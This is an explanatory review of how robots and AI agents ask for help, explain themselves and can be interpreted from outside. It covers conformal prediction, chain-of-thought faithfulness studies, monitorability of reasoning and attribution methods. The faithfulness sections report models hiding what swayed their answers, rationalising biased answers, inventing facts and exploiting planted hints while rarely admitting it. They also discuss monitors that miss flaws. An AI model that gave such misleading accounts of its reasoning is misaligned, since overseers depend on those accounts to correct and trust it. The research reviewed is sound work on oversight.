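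The 96% success rate on Mercedes-Benz production lines that Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* is compatible with this, because it measures something different. On a production line, a robot encounters the same brackets and bins repeatedly, and the people who run the line have every reason to keep them in place. Success there is an achievement, but it gives little indication of how the robot would perform if somebody moved a bin.

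Results on other tasks were more mixed. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the same model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts (up from 0% for the earlier model), took a hanging cup down and put it on a table in 75% (up from 29%), and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52% (up from 0%). The models are improving fast, but a robot that is nearly perfect at one job may still fail half the time at another.

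### Asking when more than one option remains

Occasional failures matter less if a robot can detect when it is likely to fail and ask someone first. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for doing this. An LLM planner assigns a probability to each of several possible next actions, and KnowNo keeps those above a threshold. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

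The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for building a set of answers that will include the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose we want the set to include the right action at least 90% of the time, and we have 19 practice tasks where people have marked the right action. We sort the probabilities the planner gave to the right action in each task from lowest to highest. If they begin 0.08, 0.20, 0.31, the threshold is the second lowest, 0.20.

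This works because, if the next task is drawn from the same mix as the practice tasks, its right action is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the bottom two places, which has a 2 in 20, or 10%, chance of happening.

Now someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. The planner gives 0.48 to the plastic bowl, 0.40 to the metal one, and 0.07 and 0.05 to two other actions. Both bowls score above 0.20, so the robot asks which one to use. If the planner had given 0.85 to the plastic bowl and 0.10 to the metal one, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

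In general, with $N$ practice tasks and an acceptable error rate $\varepsilon$, let $\hat{q}$ be the $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$-th smallest value of one minus the right action's probability. KnowNo keeps the set $C(x)$ of options whose probability is at least $1 - \hat{q}$, and the coverage guarantee is

$$P(y \in C(x)) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is the right action for the new task $x$. The guarantee doesn't require the planner's probabilities to be accurate. A planner with poor probabilities just produces larger sets, so the robot asks more often.

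In simulation and on real robots, KnowNo reached the success rates that users chose and needed 10–24% less human help than methods without a guarantee. Ren and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only if the person answers correctly. It also covers only the choice of action, so the robot might still mistake the metal bowl for the plastic one, or drop it.

The 90% is an average over all tasks, so results on unusual tasks can be much worse. If 90 of 100 tasks are routine and the set includes the right action in 89 of them, it could miss the right action in nine of the ten unusual tasks and still meet the target.

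### Why an unfamiliar place breaks the guarantee

Distribution shift undermines the argument about ranks. If the robot moves from the kitchen where it practised to a hospital pantry full of unfamiliar equipment, the planner will probably give the right actions lower probabilities. If half of those probabilities fall below the unchanged threshold of 0.20, the set will include the right action only half the time, not the promised 90%.

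The robot may not ask for help in these cases either. If the planner gives a wrong action a score of 0.9, only that option remains, and the robot carries it out. Methods that get a chatbot to abstain have the same weakness when the chatbot is consistently wrong. Recalibrating on tasks from the pantry would restore the guarantee there, but someone would first have to realise that the old calibration no longer applied, then mark the right action for each task.

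### Asking for help too late

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether an agent's own uncertainty can reveal a shift, using the game CoinRun. One agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and a second trained with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever a measure of its uncertainty crossed a threshold, the second agent acted as a mentor and chose the move.

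They tried five measures for deciding when the first agent should ask for help, all based on the probabilities it gave to its possible moves. All five improved its results, even when it asked very rarely. But it seldom asked when it reached the coin. It asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin, because it was confident about running right until it could go no further. A hospital robot with the same fault would go to the wrong bed before asking where to take a tray.

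Trinh and colleagues next tried a program that detects unusual observations, using either the image on the screen or the agent's internal state. Both versions did better than the measures based on the agent's moves, and the internal-state version did best. But asking at random moments worked about as well as the internal-state version and clearly beat the measures based on moves, probably because random requests are spread through the level, so some come before the agent has missed the coin.

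The researchers also trained two more programs on the test levels themselves to decide when the mentor should take over. Both did far better than calling the mentor at random, which shows how much well-timed requests could help, although in practice nobody can train on situations they haven't foreseen. The program given the screen image called the mentor in 11.4% of the steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the first agent's internal state called the mentor less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and tended to do so near ledges, where the coins often were.

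Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the first agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, no method that relies on that state could detect that the coin has moved. This conclusion may be a little too strong, because Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it, so the coin must have influenced their agent somewhat. However, the two groups trained separate agents, and a weak trace of the coin might still be too little to trigger a request for help.

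Several of the same researchers developed the problem further in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), which introduced YRC-Bench, a set of varied test environments with simulated experts. The agent never meets an expert during training, and must then decide in a changed environment when to act alone and when to hand over control.

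## Does an agent's own account of its reasoning show why it acted?

A person who takes over from an agent needs to know what it was doing and why. The CoinRun agent could not explain itself in words, but an LLM planner can give two accounts of its reasoning. It writes a chain of thought before it acts, and it will answer if someone later asks why. Each account can miss the real cause in a different way, since neither is a direct readout of what the network computed.

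### Before the action and after it

The chain of thought can be part of what causes an action, because each thought becomes part of the model's input before it chooses what to do. But the text shows very little of what the network computes, and it may omit the factor that decided the action. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the chain of thought reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trusted the text would look for the fault in the wrong place.

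An agent's explanation of an action can't have caused it, because the model generates the explanation afterwards from the record of the run and the person's question. When Smith's grocery agent suggested that it had misread his list, it was supplying a likely reason for an odd purchase. Such an explanation may still be more than a guess, because the same network is rereading much of the same text, and some of what drove the decision may also shape the answer. Experiments are needed to measure how much of it does.

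Researchers can test whether a model is candid about its reasoning by inserting a reason and checking whether the model discloses it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes adding a sentence to a model's private reasoning that tells it to leave an expected name out of its answer, and gives a reason. Some reasons are mild, such as that pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted Einstein's name, and others are extreme, such as that Einstein was human and the model hates humans. If Einstein then disappears from the answer, the researchers can check whether the model discloses why. The paper reports that the inserted reasoning affects the answers but that models don't disclose this, even though the reason was in the text they had just read.

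### Planting a hint

The standard test of a chain of thought plants the cause in the question:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

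If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably made the difference. Models also change their answers by chance, but a chance switch would often land on an option other than C. If the hint did cause the switch, a chain of thought that justifies C using only chemistry leaves out the cause. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

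Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked whichever answer was in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models' chains of thought never mentioned the ordering and contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

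Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when a hint changed a model's answer in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

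Young ran a similar test on 12 open models with 498 questions, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure, but this is poor evidence that the model had improved, because Young's hints were more explicit and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements.

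The result depends heavily on the choice of judge. Young used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning in each switched answer depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. On the same responses, the first method gave an overall rate of 69.7% and the second gave 82.6%. The table compares the two methods for each type of hint.

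| Hint | Single judge | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint goes from second lowest to highest. A phrase search counts any mention of the professor, even if the model mentions the professor's opinion and then claims to have reached C by itself. The single judge comes closer to measuring what we want to know, though it is also a language model making a judgement call.

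Young also searched for hint-related words and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. A simpler explanation is that he asked the models to select one answer and never asked what had influenced them. Either way, someone who saw only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

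### Opposite questions, same answer

Hints are artificial, and a model might reason more openly when nobody is trying to sway it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on ordinary questions. It used 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that differed only in the order of the two things compared, such as whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. In each pair, the correct answer to one question is yes and to the other is no.

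The river is in India and Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, although the correct answer is yes. In the examples shown, it based the first answer on the two hemispheres and the second on the claim that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. Each argument sounds passable alone, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards "no" and produced an argument to fit.

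The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no on similar questions, and the version it got wrong more often had to be the one whose right answer went against that lean. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short reasoning allowance, on 0.04%, or two pairs. Claude did slightly worse with a much longer allowance. It sometimes invented facts to support a yes or a no, whereas with the short allowance it had declined some questions for lack of information.

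In the hint test, Claude failed to acknowledge the hint in 75% of the cases where it changed the answer. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.04% for ordinary questions, because Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all pairs, including those where no bias had any effect. Their strict criteria also miss milder cases. Their results still show that a model can rationalise without a planted hint, and that the best models of 2025 seldom did so in this particular way.

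The cause is also uncertain, because reversing a question might change which facts the model recalls and so produce contradictory answers without any rationalising. However, the researchers found signs of the lean inside the network before the model had written any reasoning.

### Is a partial account a false one?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought shouldn't count as an explanation unless checks show that it is logically sound, includes the relevant causes, and affects the answer. If someone replaces a step with its opposite and the model still gives the same answer, that step was not a reason for the answer. Models also fail this test in maths. A model might calculate a triangle's longest side as 16, then use the correct 13 in the next step without comment, so it must have corrected the error outside the written steps. A model can also describe an addition method it didn't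 use.

The warning is relevant to robotics. Barez and colleagues sampled 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought and found that 244 treated the chain of thought as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test confuses an incomplete account with a false one. A network does many things in parallel, and any readable summary must omit some of them. On three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful. The researchers then ran two other tests on the same chains. They replaced the whole chain with three dots in one test and trained the model to forget a single reasoning step in the other, each time checking whether the answer changed. In some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful chains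 passed one of these tests.

These tests show that the written reasoning affected the answer, but not that it disclosed what mattered. The researchers' own causal analysis found that part of the hint's influence passed through chains of thought that never mentioned the hint. The professor's opinion presumably slanted the argument, which then produced the answer, but someone reading the argument would not know why it was slanted.

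They also had each model answer the same hinted question many times, reasoning that incomplete accounts should eventually mention the hint. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other two stayed below 50%, and for hints in metadata or visual markings, extra attempts made little difference. Even a model that mentions the hint in only one attempt in eight will mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 88% of the time ($1 - (7/8)^{16}$), but a person who reads a single chain of thought will usually see nothing about it.

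Barez and colleagues accept that a useful account can leave things out, so the dispute is over which omissions are acceptable. When a hint has changed an answer from B to C, the hint is hard to call a minor detail, because someone asking "why C?" most needs to know about it. But Zaman and Srivastava are right that failing the hint test doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false.

### Checking the measures themselves

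If two tests of faithfulness disagree, there is no reference answer to show which is right. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes all existing measures as proxies, because a gold standard would require knowing how the model actually reasoned. An earlier paper, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), argues that tests based only on a model's outputs measure whether those outputs are consistent with each other, rather than whether they are faithful. A model could give a consistent but false account of its reasoning.

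Researchers have started to evaluate the tests of whether a chain of thought is faithful. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), one approach has experts label chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. Another, by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, uses tasks whose outputs reveal which intermediate steps the model must have computed. The second approach supplies some of the missing ground truth, but only for tasks that can be designed this way.

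Early results suggest that a single faithfulness score is not enough to show that a model's explanations are faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares two models, one of which the researchers had independent reason to expect would be more faithful. All of their new measures could tell the models apart, but one ranked them in the opposite order from what the researchers expected. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also warns that training a model to score well on one measure may not improve its scores on others.

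### Does the account help predict what the model will do?

Another approach tests whether an explanation helps predict what the model will do next, as "because the carton was blue" did for the robot that threw out fresh milk. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the best at the time.

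In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second language model, the predictor, then has to guess what the first will say about a similar patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. It guesses once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

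$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain, and the two accuracies are the predictor's with and without the explanation. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, it gains 9 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. The conclusion was the same for chains of thought as for explanations written for users. The benefit varied by subject, from 43% for predicting diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

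Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer worked nearly as well. For the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations gave a gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for explanations from other families. The gap was smaller in the four other families tested, but a model's own explanations always gave the larger gain. Mayne and colleagues take the gap as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which seems right. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit required only a sensible account of why someone might give that answer.

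Some explanations made predictions worse. In 5–15% of cases, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so anyone who had believed its stated principle would have predicted wrongly. The predictors were all language models, so the results don't show how much the explanations would help a person.

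Developers may be able to train models to describe their own behaviour more accurately. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that finds odd behaviour in a model's responses and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, a model invented a file name for a tool call because of an instruction to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model reported that the file was missing. An agent's explanation ought to mention this kind of cause.

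The researchers then showed models their own past responses and trained them to say whether a particular edit would have changed those responses. The models improved substantially, even on prompts from a source not used in training. Earlier methods had generalised less well. Karvonen and colleagues cite one that gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on more general questions. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. That skill is harder, and it is more useful because a person asking "why?" usually doesn't know which edit to ask about.

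### When a model has to write in order to think

The hints in most tests are so easy to use that a model can act on "the answer is C" without writing anything, so the hint need not appear in its chain of thought. The evaluation organisation METR argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a chain of thought is most informative when a task is too hard to do without writing, because the model then needs it as a scratchpad.

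To test this, METR gave models maths problems they couldn't solve, along with clues that took some work to decipher. One clue was an email saying that the answer was 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta. METR classed a clue as needing a chain of thought if a model answering immediately gave the right solution a probability of 1% or less. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps of working it out.

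METR's standard was looser than the usual one. A model passed if it mentioned the clue or showed every major step in deciphering it. It passed even if it falsely claimed to have seen "7 + 8 × 2" in a dream, as long as it then worked out the sum in writing. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they did not do so reliably, even for complex clues. The visible steps may still be enough for oversight. A second model that saw only the problem, the reasoning and the answer detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't.

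That false-alarm rate would be a burden in ordinary use. If 1 run in 1,000 involved something worth catching, the detector would raise about 38 false alarms for each real one. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, and it tested models that are now old, such as Claude Opus 4.

Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so METR's argument covers less of what they do. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete with no chain of thought "is greatly expanded". OpenAI also reported that the model's reasoning is substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, but said the model's reasoning was still legible and informative.

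### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

METR's detector worked even when the reasoning wasn't strictly faithful, but monitoring can also fail when there is evidence that the reasoning is faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three open models look for security flaws in computer code. By changing the internal activity of one model, they found some evidence that a step in its written reasoning reflected something that affected its answers. They then gave a jury of language models the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and asked it to grade the analyses. For that model, the jury gave exactly the right grade 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time.

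Across the three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It unanimously accepted a claim that hidden null characters could make a program overflow its memory. Two human experts rejected the claim because all the functions involved stop reading at the same null character. The jury would still have accepted the claim if the chain of thought had perfectly reflected the mistaken reasoning behind it.

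In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave models hints from an authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but a simple rule using only the final answers did equally well. The monitor's success therefore isn't evidence that the reasoning was faithful, or even that reading it helped. Both experiments were small, but the logic doesn't depend on their size. Showing that reasoning is faithful requires comparing it with what produced the answer, and showing that it is useful for oversight requires measuring whether a particular monitor catches more with it than without it.

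Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish both kinds of evidence. They reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026 against five indicators:

- access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design
- how readable the reasoning is
- how faithful it is, on several kinds of test
- how much harmful behaviour a monitor misses
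- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the actions alone

At least one developer has reported on each of the five indicators, but none has reported on all five or published a full set of faithfulness tests. In its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted by Mayne and colleagues, Anthropic admitted that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". It now publishes scores for unfaithful thinking, and its audits still find such thinking consistently, though less in more powerful models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Google DeepMind's researchers study faithfulness, but the company doesn't systematically cover it in its safety reports. The companies use different, mostly private tests, so outsiders can't reproduce the results or use them to rank the models.

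Even a good score on these tests might not apply to the text that a user sees. Li and colleagues point out that a provider may release a summary instead of the raw reasoning, and that the summary can omit expressions of uncertainty and reversals or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A nurse who reads on a robot's screen why it is taking a tray to bed four may be reading a summary that nobody has tested for faithfulness.

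## What can be learned by studying an agent's behaviour from outside?

A nurse who doubts the text on a robot's screen can watch what the robot does instead. An engineer can also put the robot in chosen situations and record how it responds. Many explainability methods work this way. They need only an agent's inputs and outputs, or a trained policy they can query, so they also suit agents that don't use language, like the one that ran past the coin in CoinRun. Most of them give post hoc explanations, meaning the method that produces the explanation took no part in the decision. Such an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, so it needs testing just as an agent's own account does.

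### Dividing the credit for a decision

Suppose a hospital robot normally stops with probability 0.1. The probability is 0.7 if a person is near, 0.2 if the battery is low, and 0.9 if both are true. The robot stops next to a nurse while its battery is low, and we want to know how much of the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 came from the nurse and how much from the battery.

How much each factor contributes depends on which we consider first. Adding a person to the normal situation raises the probability by 0.6, but adding a person when the battery is already low raises it by 0.7. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation fairly, is a factor's average contribution over every possible order. It is $(0.6 + 0.7)/2 = 0.65$ for the person and $(0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15$ for the battery, which add up to the whole rise of 0.8.

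Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply this idea to trained agents. The credit for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr)$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(C)$ is the probability of the action when only the features in $C$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$. With two features, it is one half each time.

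Shapley proved that no other division meets a short list of fairness conditions. For example, the shares must add up to the total, and a feature that never makes a difference must get nothing. Beechey and colleagues give a surprising example of the results, a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Each party gets a third of the credit for passing a law, because any two of them form a majority.

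A share of credit is easy to misread as a prediction. The nurse's share is 0.65, but if the nurse walks away, the robot's probability of stopping falls by 0.7, from 0.9 to 0.2.

The robot example also assumes that an unknown feature can be treated as absent, but a network needs some value for every input. One common solution averages the network's output over the values that usually accompany the known features, and another averages it over all values, whatever else is known. Suppose the corridor lights are on exactly when a person is near, which is half the time. The robot ignores the lights and stops with probability 0.9 if there is a person and 0.1 if not. Under the first solution, the lights get half the credit, because knowing that they are on is equivalent to knowing that someone is there. Under the second they get none, but the calculation depends on how the robot would behave in situations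 that never occur, such as a person standing in the dark.

Beechey and colleagues also distinguish between a feature's effects on the agent's action, on the reward it receives, and on a prediction of that reward. A robot might slow down for every potted plant, so that plants strongly affect its behaviour but hardly affect whether the tray arrives. The researchers argue that earlier work often failed to distinguish these effects, and that an explanation of one can mislead someone who wanted an explanation of another.

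Exact Shapley values soon become too expensive, because the number of subsets doubles with each extra feature. Twenty features have more than a million. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a second neural network to estimate the values, which makes each explanation cheap but adds a network that can make errors of its own. (An LLM agent's context can hold thousands of words from many steps, which makes the problem harder still.)

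LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a simpler alternative. It makes many changes to one input, records how the model responds, and fits a linear formula that gives most weight to the changes closest to the original. For the hospital robot, if all four situations count equally, the best formula is

$$P(\text{stop}) \approx 0.075 + 0.65 \times \text{person near} + 0.15 \times \text{battery low}$$

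Here the weights happen to equal the Shapley values. The formula is off by 0.025 in every situation because it can't capture how a person and a low battery together raise the probability by more than the sum of their separate effects. With a large network, the errors can be much bigger, and the formula may hold only for inputs very similar to the original.

### Blurring the screen

An agent that plays video games receives thousands of pixels, and credit for a single pixel would mean little to anyone. A saliency map instead colours the regions of the screen that most affect the agent's choice. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the network's scores for its possible moves changed:

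$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

Here $I$ is the original input, $I'$ is the same input with the patch blurred, and $\pi_u$ gives the scores that the network turns into probabilities. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position uncertain. If the scores barely change, the exact position mattered little for that move.

The maps helped the researchers find a fault in the rewards given to an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man badly. The agent did not appear to be tracking the ghosts, so the researchers looked at the rewards and found that it lost no points when a ghost caught it.

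They also tested whether a map could expose an agent that succeeds for the wrong reason. They trained some agents with hint pixels at the top of the screen that indicated an expert player's likely move, and others with random pixels in the same place. The two kinds of agent played equally convincingly, but the maps clearly showed which ones relied on the hints. When 31 students watched videos of the agents playing Breakout, 35.5% correctly picked the agent without real hints as having the more robust strategy, and 58.1% did after seeing the maps. All of them watched the plain videos first, so a second viewing may account for some of the improvement.

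### Moving the bricks

The hint pixels were an easy case, because it was enough to know where the agent was looking. People usually also propose an explanation of what the agent is doing with what it sees. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

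Atrey and colleagues tested three such stories, using versions of Atari games in which they could move objects or change the score. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and can score quickly by opening a tunnel and sending the ball behind the wall. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map, but its brightness depended heavily on where it was. It dimmed when the researchers slid the bricks left and brightened when they slid them right. Mirroring the whole scene did not preserve the pattern either. The agent had therefore not learned to aim at tunnels in general, although the original map was what one would expect if it had.

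In the maps for Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. The agent may have memorised a route and used the score to track its progress along it. The researchers changed the displayed score in several ways, such as resetting it to zero every few moves. The agent did worse, often because it died early, so the score mattered. But the maps looked much the same whether a change lowered the agent's performance a lot or a little, so they didn't show how the agent was using the score.

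The researchers also found no meaningful link between an enemy's distance and its brightness on the maps over 1,000 frames of Amidar. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect. To people watching the maps, enemies had seemed to get brighter as they came closer, which suggested that the agent was watching for danger.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are good for suggesting explanations but bad for confirming them. That seems right, and it applies to some earlier findings. Greydanus and colleagues saw that as their Pong agent set up a winning shot, the saliency map highlighted the agent's own paddle and not the approaching ball. They inferred that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that beat one predictable opponent. The inference is reasonable, but a few games against a different opponent would have been better evidence than the map.

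### Fitting a decision tree to a network

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model that imitates an opaque one. VIPER, a method from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, uses a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is above the paddle, that ends in an action. It builds the tree in rounds:

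1. The network plays, and the software records each situation and the network's choice.
2. The software fits a decision tree to these records.
3. The tree plays, and the software records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
4. The software adds these records to the old ones, fits a new tree and repeats. At the end it keeps the best tree.

The third step is needed because one slightly different move can take the tree to a situation the network never reached, where the tree has no example to follow.

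VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a mistake could lose a lot of reward, so that the tree can focus its questions on them. The weight of a situation $s$ is $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, where $V(s)$ is the total reward expected if the network keeps playing and $Q(s,a)$ is the total expected if it first takes action $a$ and then continues as usual. The weight is high when the ball is about to pass the paddle, because the worst action loses a point, and low when the ball is at the far end, because the choice of move makes little difference.

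The table shows how many nodes (questions and final actions) a tree needed to reach a given score in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. DAgger is an older method that works in similar rounds but does not use the weights.

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

With VIPER, gaining the last point requires a tree six times larger. These trees also had an advantage because they received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers instead of screen images. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly less than the network (4,014 against 4,189).

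Anyone can trace a single decision through such a tree. But *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't work through the calculations of a deep tree, so a large surrogate may be little easier to understand than the network. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance, so they may be larger than necessary.

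The Pong scores measure how well a tree plays, not how often it agrees with the network. For example, Bastani and colleagues found that a 31-node tree and the network both played a simplified version of Pong perfectly in trial games. They then used software to check every possible start and found one where the ball begins near the edge, the paddle swings back and forth, and the tree may miss. The network did not fail in that case, so someone who had used the tree to explain the network would have warned people about a fault the network didn't have.

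The researchers repaired the tree by adding one question and proved that the new version never loses. They wanted to replace the network with something they could check. A tree that controls the agent shows exactly how the agent makes decisions, which is an argument for building readable agents from the start. If the network stays in control, the tree only imitates it.

### Splitting the reward

Reward decomposition explains a choice by the kinds of reward the agent expects from it. The designers divide the reward into named parts, and the agent learns a separate estimate for each, so that $Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$. Suppose our hospital robot can take a short route through a busy ward or a long route around it. It expects 8 points for speed and −6 for disturbing people on the short route, and 5 and −1 on the long one. The totals are 2 and 4, so it takes the long route, which gains 5 points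 for disturbing fewer people and loses only 3 for speed. Atrey and colleagues mention a 2019 method of this kind, by Zoe Juozapaitis and colleagues, as an alternative to saliency maps. The parts mean something to a person, unlike the pixels in a saliency map. But the designers have to build the split into training, so the method can't easily explain an agent that already exists, and the estimates may not match what will happen.

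### What would have changed the decision?

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have led the agent to act differently. For the robot beside the nurse, removing the person lowers the probability of stopping from 0.9 to 0.2, while charging the battery only lowers it to 0.7, so "it would probably have kept going if nobody had been there" is a good explanation. The change is harder to construct for images. In 2019, Matthew Olson and colleagues trained a network to generate altered game screens on which an agent would choose a different move. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method in which the user instead suggests a different sequence of actions, and the explanation shows that it would fail, break a rule or be less efficient. Running the agent on the changed input can test a counterfactual. However, many different changes may alter the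 same decision, and the smallest one may be impossible.

### Having a language model read the tree

A decision path is still awkward for most people to read. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn the path into an explanation in ordinary English. They fitted a decision tree to an agent's behaviour, then took only the path through the tree that led to the action in question. They converted the questions and answers along that path into text and gave them to the model, along with a description of the task and some examples.

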